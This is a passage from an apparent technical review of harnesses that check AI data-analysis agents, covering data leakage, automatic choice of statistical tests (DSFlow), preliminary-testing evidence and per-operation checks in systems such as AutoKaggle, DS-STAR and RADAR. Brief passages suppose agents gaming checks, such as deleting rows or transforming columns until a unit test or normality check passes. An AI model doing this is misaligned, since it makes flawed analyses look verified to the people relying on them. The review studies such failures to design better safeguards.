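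Duplicated participants stand in for repeated measurements, such as several scans of one person treated as different people. Splitting the data first doesn't help if one person's scans or hospital visits end up on both sides of the split. *Model validation in machine learning* recommends grouping each source record with everything derived from it before splitting. Roth tried grouping on only one dataset, of advertising clicks, where ignoring the groups added 0.01 to the result. Most public datasets have no identity column, so the large benchmark provides little evidence about hospitals with returning patients.

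When an outcome is rare, analysts sometimes generate extra cases by blending existing ones. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) discusses how doing this before the split puts near-copies of the same cases in both the training and test data. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, adding copies of rare cases before the split inflated the AUC by 0.247 with 50 rows and by 0.069 with 2,000.

In time series, even steps that use no separate outcome column can cause leakage. Suppose an agent forecasts monthly admissions from the previous twelve months. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) warns against cutting the series into such windows before splitting it into training and test sets. Because the windows overlap, the month to be predicted in a test window may also appear in a training window.

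*Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) proves that a similar problem affects a method for separating a series into slow and fast movements. If an analyst applies the method once to the whole series, its values for a test month contain information from later months. The remedy is to repeat the separation for each forecast, using only the data available at that point. Distinguishing inputs from outcomes offers little protection in forecasting, because each month's outcome is used as an input to the next month's forecast.

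### What a split-first rule would prevent

A harness may require the agent to split the data before preprocessing it. On an ordinary table with many more rows than columns, this rule makes almost no measurable difference to the result if the agent is only rescaling values or filling in blanks. It matters much more if the agent chooses columns by their relationship to the outcome, averages outcomes within categories or generates extra cases. In a study with thousands of columns and a few dozen people, breaking the rule can produce a measured error of 3% when the true error is 50%.

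An agent could obey this rule and still choose its model on the holdout, put one patient's visits in both the training and holdout data, train on data from after the holdout period, or use a column recorded after the prediction would be made. A harness builder with limited time should therefore start with how the agent makes the split, what each column contains and how often the agent can see holdout scores, then move to the preprocessing steps that use outcomes. A warning would usually be enough for rescaling, unless the table has many columns for its number of rows.

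Roth argues against such exceptions, claiming that the size and shape of a dataset explain almost none of the variation in inflation once the type of leak is known. This seems to conflict with Roth's own results, in which the effect of choosing columns rose from 0.001 to 0.018 on wider tables. A better reason to make no exception for rescaling is that a pipeline already rescales in the right order, so an agent that uses one never needs the warning.

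## Required assumption checks and automatic choice of method

A rule such as "fit only on training data" is the same for every table, but whether a straight line or a t-test is suitable depends on the table's values. Code can therefore prevent a badly chosen method only by examining the data first.

Every statistical method has assumptions, the conditions under which its guarantees hold. An assumption check is a calculation on the data to detect signs that one of these conditions fails. In the cancer-genetics example, where a few extreme tumours produced a significant association, the agent could run a check by leaving out each tumour in turn and measuring how far the fitted line moves.

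A harness can report the result of a check, or it can warn the agent when the check fails. *TusoAI* (2025), a system whose agents try to improve scientific methods, instructs them to print a model's key assumptions and to emit a warning when the data appear to violate them, but the agents can still continue after a warning.

A harness can also use the result of a check to choose the method. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) gives an example with counts, such as the number of falls on a ward each week. The Poisson model, a common choice for counts, assumes that their variance equals their mean. If a check shows that the variance is larger, a different model should replace the Poisson model. *AgroDesign* (2026), a Python library for farming experiments, is stricter and treats a conclusion as valid only if tests find no evidence against the model's assumptions.

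When an assumption check determines which method is used, it becomes part of the analysis and can change the error rate of the test that follows. A check that only produces a report or a warning has no effect on the analysis unless someone acts on it.

### How DSFlow accepts or overrides a method

Nie and Chen (2026), in *DSFlow*, describe an agent whose checks choose the method. They presented it in November 2026. It handles a request as follows:

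1. A language model reads the request and proposes a plan, which names the task, the column to predict, the input columns, a preferred method and a measure of success.
2. Code compares the plan with the uploaded table. If the request names a missing column or two conflicting targets, the system asks the user. If the plan names an unsupported method, the language model has to plan again, and code supplies a standard method if it keeps failing.
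3. Diagnostic code examines the data and accepts the preferred method or overrides it.
4. The system runs the chosen method, and code checks that the output has the right structure.
5. Code writes the report and logs the method requested, the method used and the evidence for any change.

The planning stage doesn't need a strong model. Nie and Chen tried 25 requests with two old Meta models, the smaller with 8 billion parameters. Both produced valid plans for all 21 requests that reached planning, and the system asked for clarification in all four cases that needed it.

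The usual default for predicting a number is ordinary least squares (OLS), which fits the line that minimises the sum of the squared errors. Because the errors are squared, one row with a very large error can pull the whole line towards it. DSFlow looks for such rows in the training data with three measures. Leverage is how unusual a row's inputs are. The studentized residual is how far the row's outcome is from the prediction of a model fitted without that row, relative to the normal size of such errors. Cook's distance combines the two to measure how much the model's predictions change if the row is left out.

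With *n* training rows and *d* inputs, the cutoffs are 2(*d* + 1)/*n* for leverage, 3 for the absolute residual and 4/*n* for Cook's distance. A row is high priority if it exceeds all three cutoffs or if its Cook's distance is more than ten times the cutoff. The system also checks how much the model's coefficients shift and whether a robust model predicts about as well as the best alternative.

The replacement is Huber regression, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. Doubling a large error doubles its contribution, whereas OLS would quadruple it.

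### The housing and ring cases

Nie and Chen added two extreme rows to 5,000 housing records. OLS predicted holdout prices with a root mean squared error (a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses) of 127,139. DSFlow switched to Huber regression and got 100,131, which is 21% lower. OLS did equally well, at 100,122, without the three most influential training rows, so the gain came from limiting the effect of a few rows. DSFlow did this without deleting any, which is an advantage when an extreme row may be genuine.

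The diagnostics may not have been necessary. DSFlow's report on this case also lists errors of about 102,600 for robust regression, 123,100 for a random forest and 137,000 for a variant of OLS, apparently from cross-validation on the training data. If so, an agent that included robust regression in an ordinary cross-validation comparison would have picked it without calculating Cook's distance.

The other case is clustering, which means sorting rows into groups without an outcome to predict. The data were 1,000 artificial points forming a central disc and two rings around it. K-means, the usual default, assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, so it cuts the rings into slices. A standard quality score was best at about six slices. DSFlow instead links each point to its nearest neighbours and counts the separate pieces. It found the same three pieces with anything from 6 to 20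 neighbours. It then switched to spectral clustering, which groups points by their links, and recovered the disc and both rings.

Nie and Chen gave the same files and requests to three general assistants, running each system three times. On a checklist of seven criteria per run, DSFlow met 42 of 42, Manus 19, Gemini 10 and ChatGPT 8. Two of ChatGPT's reports correctly described the problem with the rings and recommended a suitable method, but ChatGPT never ran it. This is good evidence for having a failed check trigger the suitable method automatically, since a warning would only have repeated what was already in those two reports.

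The scores deserve little weight. Nie and Chen chose both cases to exercise DSFlow's overrides, and DSFlow's three runs repeated the same fixed computation. One of them scored the results alongside a graduate student, and they settled 13 of their 15 disagreements in favour of the author's rating. The competitors were the light, fast models available in June 2026, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and far stronger models existed by November.

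### Correct routes and overridden valid models

Another experiment bypassed the language model and gave the diagnostic code ready-made plans for 80 artificial datasets. Every plan asked for the simple method, which was right for half of the datasets:

| Policy | Clean linear data | Linear data with two extreme rows | Round clusters | Disc and rings | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSFlow's diagnostics | 18/20 | 19/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 | 77/80 |
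| Always the simple method | 20/20 | 0/20 | 20/20 | 0/20 | 40/80 |
| Always the complex method | 0/20 | 20/20 | 0/20 | 20/20 | 40/80 |

The two fixed policies score exactly half by design. The figure of 77 also comes from a version of the clustering check that Nie and Chen had corrected. They then froze the code and got 39 of 40 right on new datasets. This is better evidence, although those datasets came from the same four recipes.

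DSFlow overrode 2 of the 20 valid linear models, a false rejection rate of 10%. When Nie and Chen multiplied the three cutoffs by 0.75 or 0.5, it overrode all 20. Halving the cutoffs lowers the leverage cutoff from twice the average leverage to the average, and about 13% of ordinary rows have a residual beyond the new cutoff of 1.5. Among 800 training rows, some are bound to exceed all three cutoffs. With looser cutoffs, DSFlow overrode only one valid model and still caught 19 of the 20 contaminated datasets.

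None of this affected the median prediction error, which was about 1.013 at every setting. Always using the complex method gave the same median error in regression and a perfect median score in clustering. On these datasets, the diagnostics kept the simpler method where it was adequate but did not improve the typical result. An analyst might still prefer the simpler method because it is easier to explain. If accuracy were the only concern, the analyst could have used the complex method every time, although a few bad failures might not show up in the median.

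### The argument for compulsory checks

A holdout can expose a poor method in prediction. There is usually no such safeguard when an agent tests whether two groups differ, so the case for compulsory checks looks stronger there. It has three premises:

1. The test's error guarantee needs the assumption.
2. The check detects when the assumption fails.
3. Checking first and then choosing a test keeps the error rate at its stated level.

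If all three hold, a harness should require the check and use its result to choose the test. Many human researchers already work this way. In *Orthogonal Drug Pooling Enhances Phenotype-Based Discovery of Ocular Antiangiogenic Drugs*, a study of zebrafish larvae, the choice among three tests depends on checks for normality and equal variances.

The premise about the guarantee is sound, although a test may still work well enough when its assumption fails. The statistical literature on preliminary testing, most of which concerns the t-test, largely contradicts the claims about detection and error rates.

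Student's t-test compares the means of two groups by dividing their difference by an estimate of how much that difference would vary by chance. It assumes that both groups have the same variance and pools their data to make the estimate. Welch's t-test estimates each group's variance separately and lowers the degrees of freedom, which determine how large the result must be to count as significant. An obvious rule is to require a test for equal variances, then use Student's test if it passes and Welch's if it fails.

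Pearce and Derrick, in *Preliminary Testing*, work through an example with exam scores out of 20 from two tutorial groups:

- Group 1: one score of 9, five of 12, three of 13 and three of 14
- Group 2: three scores of 15, two of 16, and one each of 9, 10, 11, 14, 17, 18 and 19

The check is Levene's test, which measures how far each score lies from the centre of its group and compares the average distances. The centre can be the mean or the median, and the choice reverses the conclusion:

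| | Distances from the mean | Distances from the median |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance, group 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average distance, group 2 | 2.39 | 2.25 |
| p-value of Levene's test | 0.030 | 0.071 |
| Test chosen | Welch's | Student's |
| p-value for the difference in means | 0.051 | 0.046 |
| Conclusion at the 0.05 threshold | No significant difference | Significant difference |

Pearce and Derrick report that the statistics programs SPSS and Minitab both use the name "Levene's test", although SPSS uses the mean and Minitab uses the median. Because the groups are the same size, the two t-tests produce the same ratio, 2.12, and differ only in their degrees of freedom, which are 22 for Student's and about 15 for Welch's. The evidence is practically identical in both columns, but an agent that reports only "significant" or "not significant" would give opposite answers depending on a default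 setting in its software.

### How a missed difference raises the error rate

Simulations can show which procedure makes more mistakes, which the exam scores can't because nobody knows whether those groups truly differ. Suppose the hospital compares the pulse of 10 patients on a new drug with that of 60 patients on an old one. The drugs have the same average effect, but the standard deviation is 1.6 times as large with the new one. In simulations of groups like these, Zimmerman and Zumbo (2009), in *Hazards in Choosing Between Pooled and Separate-Variances t Tests*, found that Student's test gave a false positive about 15% of the time and Welch's about 5%. Student's test pools the variability of both groups, and the 60 steadier patients dominate that estimate, so it understates the uncertainty in the average for the other 10.

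Now add a check, the F-test, which compares the two sample variances directly. At the usual 5% level, and if pulses follow a normal distribution, it detects this difference only about half the time. A numerical calculation gives roughly these results:

| Result of the check | How often | Test used | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 48% | Student's | 17% |
| Fails | 52% | Welch's | 1.5% |
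| Both together | 100% | Either | 9% |

The equal-variance check passes when the ten pulses happen to look steady, which is also when Student's test is most likely to give a false positive. The workflow then runs Welch's test only on samples in which the ten pulses look erratic, where its false positive rate is below 5%. That rate averages 5% only if Welch's test is also run on the steady-looking samples.

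Zimmerman (2004), in *A note on preliminary tests of equality of variances*, found the same problem in simulations with Levene's test. The two-stage procedure did not protect the significance level, and Welch's test became less valid when used only after a significant Levene's result. Zimmerman concludes that checking usually makes matters worse, which is true compared with always using Welch's test. In the hospital example, however, checking still beats always using Student's test, by 9% to 15%. Flores and Ocaña (2018), in *Heteroscedasticity irrelevance when testing means difference*, found the same ordering in simulations.

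One fix is to make the check more sensitive. Kellermann, Nguyen and colleagues, in *A Simulation Study of the Independent Means t-test*, found that the two-stage procedure controls errors about as well as a close relative of Welch's test once the check uses a significance level above 0.20. At that level, more datasets fail the check, so the better test is used more often.

Flores and Ocaña suggest using Student's test only if the data show that the variances are close enough not to matter, and Welch's test otherwise. An ordinary check assumes equal variances until the data show otherwise, so a small sample can pass because it contains little information. The procedure controlled errors well, but small groups of unequal size rarely provided enough evidence that the variances were similar, so it nearly always chose Welch's test.

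### What happens after a normality check

The evidence on normality checks is more mixed. Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012), in *To test or not to test*, drew pairs of equal-sized groups from the same population and applied the Shapiro-Wilk test, a common check for normality. They used Student's t-test if the check passed and the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks and doesn't assume normality, if it failed.

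One of their populations was exponential, which is strongly skewed, with many small values and a few large ones. With 30 values per group and no check, Student's test gave about 5% false positives. Among the pairs of groups that passed a check of their combined residuals at the 5% level, the false positive rate was 61%. Yet the rate for the whole procedure was 4.8%.

The overall rate is a weighted average:

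P(error) = P(pass) × P(error after passing) + P(fail) × P(error after failing)

The Shapiro-Wilk test nearly always rejects normality for exponential data in groups this large, so the first term is tiny. The few pairs that pass do not represent their population, and tests on them are very unreliable. Rochon and colleagues conclude that checking for normality did little harm in the cases they studied but was unnecessary.

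The relevant error rate depends on what the harness does when the check fails. If it switches to the Mann-Whitney test, the 4.8% rate applies. If it accepts a conclusion only when the check passes, as *AgroDesign* does, every accepted result comes from the group with the 61% error rate. Rochon and colleagues consider that rate mostly theoretical, because it describes researchers who keep collecting samples until one looks normal. But an agent can easily do something similar by dropping rows or transforming a column until the check passes. A harness with a required check therefore needs to record every attempt or specify in advance what the agent must do when the check fails.

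### When checking first helps

Shamsudheen and Hennig (2023), in *Should We Test the Model Assumptions Before Running a Model-based Test?*, defend checking, although they accept that a check can't ensure that an assumption holds. Checking can even make a true assumption false, because if samples that don't look normal are discarded, those that remain don't quite follow a normal distribution. But real data never satisfy an assumption exactly anyway. They argue that the check and the tests it chooses between should be judged as one procedure, by how often it produces false positives and misses real effects.

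Their simulation used groups of 20 and 30 and a Shapiro-Wilk check that chose between Welch's test and a rank test equivalent to Mann-Whitney. The table shows how often each approach missed a real difference:

| Shape of the data | Always Welch's | Always the rank test | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| Heavy-tailed (more extreme values) | 41.3% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Mildly skewed | 8.7% | 7.8% | 7.4% |
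| Exponential | 33.9% | 48.5% | 48.5% |

Checking first performed nearly as well as the better test in three of the four rows, and its false positive rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.3%. In the exponential row, the check usually detected that the data weren't normal, but the procedure then switched to a worse test. A failed assumption is not by itself a reason to expect the alternative test to do better.

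Shamsudheen and Hennig also consider a researcher who expects half of all datasets to be normal, a quarter heavy-tailed and a quarter mildly skewed. Checking assumptions first would miss 12.5% of real differences, compared with 13.0% for the rank test and 16.4% for Welch's test. The ranking depends on those expectations. If the last quarter is exponential instead, the rates from the same table are nearly equal, at 22.8% for checking first, 23.2% for the rank test and 22.7% for Welch's.

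They then prove that checking first can beat both fixed choices under four conditions:

- The test that needs the assumption is clearly better when the assumption holds.
- The alternative is clearly better when it fails.
- The check can tell these situations apart.
- The result of the check is nearly independent of the results of the main tests.

The proof also shows how large the benefit is. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference. Let *a* be the first test's advantage in power when the assumption holds, *b* the alternative's advantage when it fails, and *c* the difference in how often the check rejects in the two situations. Checking first adds *abc*/(*a* + *b*) to the power of either test alone, if the check is independent of both tests and the mix of datasets is one where they do equally well. For the normal and heavy-tailed rows above, *a* is 0.014 and *b* is 0.154, so even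 a perfect check (*c* = 1) would add only about 1.3 percentage points. The benefit is much larger for someone who would otherwise use Welch's test on heavy-tailed data every time. Checking mainly protects against a bad fixed choice and adds little when a good one is available.

The variance check fails the first condition, because Student's test is hardly better than Welch's when the variances are equal. The condition also seems not to be met in DSFlow's test data, since the complex methods did as well as the simple ones at the median.

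### Robust methods as the default

The alternative is to choose a method that tolerates the likely violations and use it every time. Zimmerman and Zumbo recommend Welch's test whenever the groups differ in size, regardless of what a check finds. *Why Psychologists Should by Default Use Welch's t-test Instead of Student's t-test* (2017) argues for the same default, and Minitab's *2-Sample t-Test* explains that the program's automated assistant already follows it. According to Minitab, Welch's test also works well on data that aren't normal if the samples are large enough. An agent's harness could easily use the same default, which would give the agent one fewer choice to make after seeing the data.

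In supplementary data for *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test*, de Winter argues that groups with equal means but unequal variances are often implausible, because a difference in means usually comes with a difference in spread. If so, the false positives that Welch's test prevents may be rare in practice. De Winter suggests comparing whole distributions instead, but that answers a different question. A hospital that wants to know whether average stays got shorter would still need a test of means.

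A method described as "robust" can also be a poor default. Kellermann and colleagues tested a version of the t-test that trims the most extreme values from each group, and found that with skewed data, trimming more produced more false positives. This is probably because trimming shifts the mean of a skewed group, and shifts it further when the group is more spread out, so two groups with equal means can have different trimmed means. Pearce and Derrick found that none of the four tests they tried, including Welch's and Mann-Whitney, kept its false positive rate between 2.5% and 7.5% for every combination of group sizes and data shapes. On average, the false positive rate of their best procedure with assumption checks was about as close to 5% as that of the best single test.

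For comparing two means, the evidence favours using Welch's test as a fixed default and reporting the checks alongside it. Automatic overrides are easier to justify when the candidate methods give very different answers and a diagnostic clearly distinguishes the situations, as with DSFlow's rings. Nie and Chen varied the main cutoff in the clustering check from 0.50 to 1.00, and all 40 decisions stayed correct. However, they tested only one kind of ring, and real data will seldom separate as clearly.

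Checks and robust defaults don't help with some of the most damaging violations. All the tests in this section assume that the rows are independent. If the hospital's 40 rows come from 25 patients, some of whom visited several times, both Welch's test and Mann-Whitney can give misleading p-values. If the table has no patient numbers, the agent may be unable to detect this from the data. *Tea* (2019), an early system for choosing statistical tests automatically, requires users to state assumptions about their data based on their knowledge of the subject. An agent could likewise ask the hospital whether any patient appears more than once.

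## Staged pipelines and checks on each operation

Before an agent can test or model anything, it has to find files, join tables, filter rows and fill in missing values. It can make a silent error at any of these steps, and even a well-chosen statistical test is no use if it is run on the wrong rows. A harness can check for such errors at the end of each stage or at each operation.

### Gates, operation checks and schedulers

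A gate tests the output of a finished stage, such as a cleaned table. An operation check compares the details of a single request from the agent, such as a filter or a join, with what the harness has already observed about the data. The check usually happens before the request runs, and it acts as a guard if it can reject the request. A gate can catch the combined effect of many steps but may not reveal which step was at fault, while an operation check identifies the step but does not cover the rest of the analysis.

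An ordinary workflow scheduler does neither. Airflow, a widely used example, runs tasks that a developer has already written, in an order the developer has set. A task normally counts as successful if it ends without an error, even if it was a join that lost half the patients. The developer can add a task that counts the patients and stops the run if the number is wrong, which amounts to a gate. But if the check fails, the scheduler can only stop or rerun the same code, whereas an agent can read the reason for the failure and write different code.

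Zhou and colleagues make a similar distinction. They use "workflow" for the sequence of steps an agent takes on a task, and "workflow harness" for the structure that controls those steps. They divide the harness into five functional stages:

1. Perception: finding out what the data contain
2. Planning: choosing what to do
3. Execution: running the code
4. Verification: checking the results along the way
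5. Repair: correcting a fault and resuming from a sound point

The agent can return to any of these as often as needed, unlike the stages of a pipeline, such as cleaning and modelling, which usually come in a fixed order. Gates and operation checks are part of verification, and their error messages trigger repair.

### AutoKaggle's phases and unit tests

*AutoKaggle* (Li, Zang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system with gates for Kaggle prediction competitions. The system works through six phases: understanding the competition, a first look at the data, cleaning, a closer look, feature engineering (creating and selecting input columns), and modelling. Five agents share the work. The Reader summarises the competition, the Planner writes a plan for each phase, the Developer writes the code, the Reviewer scores the other agents' work, and the Summarizer writes a report.

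Once the Developer's code runs without an error, the harness applies unit tests, most of which inspect the files that the code produced. If a test fails, the Developer tries to fix the code. It has up to five attempts, and the system can repeat a phase up to three times before the whole run fails. There are 25 tests, covering three of the six phases:

| Phase | Tests | What they check |
|---|---|---|
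| Cleaning | 11 | The files exist and open, with no blanks, duplicate rows or duplicate columns. The outcome column is present, and the training and test tables otherwise have the same columns. |
| Feature engineering | 8 | The files exist and are large enough, the number of columns is acceptable, and the columns still match. |
| Modelling | 6 | The file of predictions has the same number of rows, column names, row labels and range of values as the competition's sample file. |

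When Li and colleagues removed the tests and ran the system on four competitions, the share of runs that produced a valid set of predictions fell from 85% to 10%. This drop is little evidence about silent errors, because a valid set of predictions can still be badly wrong. The tests probably helped by catching a missing column or a malformed file before it made later code crash. All 149 errors that Li and colleagues list by type are of kinds that stop the code, such as a wrong column name or a timeout.

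### What a unit test can catch

Suppose the hospital's manager asks how long adults admitted as emergencies usually stay. The agent cleans the table of 40 patients, joins it to a table of blood results and selects the emergency patients. Three things go wrong:

| Fault | Unit test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two pulse readings are still blank | The cleaned table has no blanks | Fails, so the agent fills them in |
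| The join drops three patients who had no blood test | The number of patients is the same before and after the join | Fails, so the agent changes the join |
| The 26 emergency patients include six children | The table has no blanks or duplicates, and every stay is a positive number | Passes |

The last fault is an error of scope, meaning the agent analysed the wrong population. Nothing is wrong with the table itself, so a test of the table can't find the fault. A test for children would catch it, but somebody would have to know that the question was about adults to write it.

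An agent can pass the test for blanks by deleting the two patients with blank readings, so that test needs a row count alongside it. AutoKaggle's cleaning phase has no such count. In its *Titanic* competition, 687 of the 891 passengers in the training table have no cabin number. An agent that deleted every row with a blank would keep at most 204 passengers and still pass all the cleaning tests. The file-size test in the next phase might catch this, depending on its threshold. Deleting rows from the test table would certainly be caught, but only at the end, when the number of predictions didn't match the sample file.

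None of the 25 tests looks for leakage either, so the hospital's length-of-stay column would pass them all.

### Rule-based checks in data-to-paper

Another system from 2024, data-to-paper, takes a dataset with a written description and produces a complete research paper in 17 steps. Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*, describe four levels of checks on its code:

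1. Static checks read the code without running it and confirm that it has the required sections. In one run, the harness told the agent that the section for saving additional results was missing.
2. Runtime checks catch errors, warnings and forbidden actions while the code runs.
3. Package guardrails are modified versions of common libraries. They restrict functions that models tend to misuse and let the harness check how the code formats p-values.
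4. Output checks confirm that the code created every requested file, with the right contents and format.

Code that passes these rules then goes to a language model for review. Every number in the paper's results section must link to a value in the code's output or to a formula based on such values. If the agent writes a placeholder because it can't find a number, the harness abandons the run. This is a strong defence against invented figures, though not against faulty analyses.

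The journal version by Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024) reports how often errors got past these safeguards. The system wrote ten papers on two simple datasets without human help, and two of the papers contained fundamental errors. It did worse on a dataset of infections among health workers, which came as two files covering uneven time periods. In four unattended runs, the system incorrectly merged the files or combined the time periods, which distorted the data. The rules covered the structure of the code and the format of its output, so an incorrect merge can still pass them.

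The system also made more errors when the task was broader. When it had to repeat a published comparison of several models for predicting how deep to place a child's breathing tube, 90% of its papers were wrong. With fewer models to compare, 10% to 20% were wrong. A few short comments from a person made all three supervised runs of the hardest version accurate.

All these runs had the checks switched on, so the figures count the errors that remained and can't show how many the checks removed. They also come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current models. Broader tasks needed more rounds of correction before the code passed the rules, a pattern that may hold for newer models too. Ifargan and colleagues suggest using a high number of rounds as a warning that a task is too complex.

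### Repeated verification in DS-STAR

Fixed tests catch only the faults that someone foresaw. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DS-STAR*, used a language model as the judge instead. Their system works as follows:

1. For each data file, an agent writes and runs a script that describes the contents.
2. A planner proposes one step, and a coder turns the plan so far into code and runs it.
3. A verifier reads the question, plan, code and output, and judges whether the plan is sufficient to answer the question.
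4. If it isn't, a router either requests another step or picks out a faulty one. The system deletes a faulty step and everything after it, and the planner continues from there.
5. The loop ends when the verifier accepts the plan or after 20 rounds.

The system deletes faulty steps rather than correcting them because corrected versions tended to become too complicated, and the router then flagged them again. After 20 rounds without approval, the system answers anyway with whatever plan it has, so the approval check can't block a doubtful answer.

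Nam and colleagues removed parts of the system and tested it on DABStep, a benchmark of 450 questions about financial data, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Version | Easy questions correct | Hard questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87.5% | 45.2% |
| No verifier | 83.3% | 34.7% |
| No router, so the planner can only add steps | 79.2% | 40.0% |
| No descriptions of the files | 75.0% | 27.0% |

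The version without a verifier also wrote its whole plan at once and accepted any code that ran, so its 10.5-point drop on hard questions reflects the loss of both verification and step-by-step planning. Removing the file descriptions hurt performance more than removing the verifier, so good descriptions of the data seem at least as valuable as a verifier.

Yan and colleagues later ran DS-STAR with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. The tasks included all of DABStep, 500 from DA-Code and 104 from KramaBench, which requires agents to find the right files in large mixed collections. The 405 silent errors among 580 failures cited earlier came from these runs, even though checking answers was central to DS-STAR's design. The audit counted only runs that scored zero, so it left out runs that earned partial credit, some of which probably contained silent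 errors too.

### How RADAR checks an operation

In response, Yan and colleagues built RADAR, which they described in September 2026. DSFlow compares a whole plan with the uploaded table before running anything, and RADAR makes a similar comparison for each operation. It first surveys the files, recording what each one contains, where it found each piece of information, and whether it inspected all or only part of the file.

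The agent then uses eight types of operation: searching for files, running shell commands, loading a table, stacking several tables, inspecting columns, querying tables in SQL, running Python code and submitting an answer. Each type has named fields that code can read. A query, for example, must include its SQL, its input tables and a name for its output. After running the query, RADAR stores these fields with details it observed, such as the output's columns and number of rows. RADAR can look up this record when a later query uses that output.

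Before running a query, RADAR goes through its rules one at a time:

1. If the rule can't handle this form of SQL, skip it.
2. Look up the observations that the rule needs. If they are incomplete, skip the rule.
3. If the observations conflict with the query, reject it and tell the agent what the conflict is, what RADAR observed and how the agent might revise the query.

The agent's query runs unless a rule rejects it, so missing information never causes a rejection. This reduces false rejections but lets more errors through.

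The rule for filters shows how exact the evidence must be. In the earlier example, an agent filtered for `country = 'United States'` in a column that spells it "USA", and RADAR could reject the filter only with a complete list of the column's values. It counts a list as complete if:

0 < *d* ≤ *τ* and |*L*| = |set(*L*)| = *d*

Here *d* is the number of different non-blank values in the column, and *τ* is the largest number that RADAR will list. *L* is the list it obtained by inspecting the column, |*L*| is the length of that list, and |set(*L*)| is the length after removing repeats. With an invented limit of 50, the rule would work like this:

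| What RADAR has seen | *d* | Length of *L* | Complete? | What happens to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value: USA and Canada | 2 | 2 | Yes | RADAR rejects it and returns both values |
| The first 50 of 60 countries | 60 | 50 | No | It runs |
| A preview of the first five rows | Unknown | No list | No | It runs |

In the first case, the agent can see its mistake and change the filter to "USA".

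Even a complete list can lead to a false rejection. If the manager asks how many patients came from France and none did, a filter for France is reasonable and would correctly return zero, but the rule would reject it because France isn't in the list. The harm is small, since the agent can tell from the values RADAR returns that the answer is zero.

Another rule concerns merges. One task asked for two top-five rankings side by side, and an agent without RADAR merged them without a key, the condition that determines which rows belong together. The merge therefore paired each row in one ranking with all five in the other. It produced a tidy 25-row table with no error message, but most of the pairs were meaningless.

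RADAR rejects a merge like this when both tables have more than one row and the query contains no pairing condition. The agent must then add a condition or state that it wants every combination. In this case, it paired the entries by rank. The second option lets valid analyses that need every combination proceed. However, the rule checks only that a pairing condition exists, so a merge on the wrong key would pass.

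### Rejection and advice

RADAR also rejects a column name that isn't in any input table, though only for the forms of SQL it can handle. It rejects a final answer that has the wrong type or lacks a required file. In each case, it has definite evidence of a conflict.

When the evidence of an error is inconclusive, RADAR only advises the agent. If a filter or join runs but returns no rows, RADAR examines the values involved and sends a diagnosis with the empty result. The agent decides whether to change the query, because an empty result can be correct. This second check can catch the `'United States'` filter when RADAR has seen only a preview.

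In another example, an agent without RADAR lost a whole year of data through an inner join, which keeps only the rows that have a match in both tables. With RADAR, the record of an earlier inspection showed which year was missing, and the agent used it to repair the analysis.

RADAR can also have a language model repair SQL that fails to run. It discards any repair that draws on different data from the original query, and records both versions. This prevents a repair from removing an error message by switching to another table.

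Mistaken advice should do less damage than a mistaken rejection because the agent can ignore the advice. However, the agent that Bao and colleagues tested acted on false alarms.

### Results on 1,054 tasks

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR using the same model:

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a silent error | 405 | 289 |
| Tasks with no answer | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors as a share of delivered answers | 41.8% | 28.1% |
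| Errors of transformation, such as a bad merge | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Errors of scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |

RADAR made fewer silent errors even though it answered 60 more tasks. Most of the improvement came from fewer transformation errors, which fell by 8.7 percentage points. Scope errors fell by only 2 points and make up more than half of the silent errors that remain. This breakdown calls for some caution because each faulty answer received only one label, and Yan and colleagues don't say who or what assigned it.

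DS-STAR and RADAR differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show how much the checks contributed. Removing parts of RADAR is more informative:

| Version | Silent errors | KramaBench score | DA-Code score | DABStep score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 289 | 72.3 | 52.9 | 52.4 |
| Without checks, advice or repair | 377 | 64.6 | 50.6 | 42.2 |
| Without initial evidence from the files | 409 | 61.6 | 48.9 | 44.2 |
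| DS-STAR | 405 | 48.4 | 46.4 | 32.9 |

Adding the checks, advice and repair reduced silent errors from 377 to 289 (23%). This is the best available estimate of their effect, although it doesn't separate rejection from advice and repair. When RADAR kept its checks but started without evidence from the files, it made about as many silent errors as DS-STAR. An agent that starts from the wrong files can make errors that no later check will detect. Similarly, in DS-STAR's own tests, its file descriptions mattered more than its verifier.

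Even with its checks, RADAR was faster and cheaper on KramaBench than DS-STAR and smolagents Deep Research, the competitor with the best score. RADAR cost $1.16 for all 104 tasks and averaged 89 seconds per task, compared with $3.47 and 307 seconds for DS-STAR and $6.38 and 636 seconds for smolagents Deep Research. When Yan and colleagues supplied the right files in advance, RADAR and DS-STAR cost about the same ($0.91 and $0.93), but RADAR was still much faster, at 67 seconds against 245. One likely reason is that RADAR's rules are ordinary code, whereas DS-STAR calls a language model every time it verifies a plan.

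On DABStep, RADAR answered 47.1% of the hard questions correctly, compared with 22.8% for DS-STAR. On the easy questions it did worse, with 80.6% against 86.1%. The difference is four of 72 questions, so it could be chance, but the checks may also have blocked or diverted some valid simple analyses. Yan and colleagues don't report how many rejections were mistaken, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

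The gain on hard questions also depends on the model. DS-STAR's 45.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, reported by Nam and colleagues, is close to RADAR's score with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. RADAR also seems to help other models. On KramaBench, it scored 0.738 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, while the best competitor using that model scored 0.610. With the older GPT-4.1 mini, RADAR scored 0.460 and the best competitor scored 0.359.

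### Why errors of scope survive

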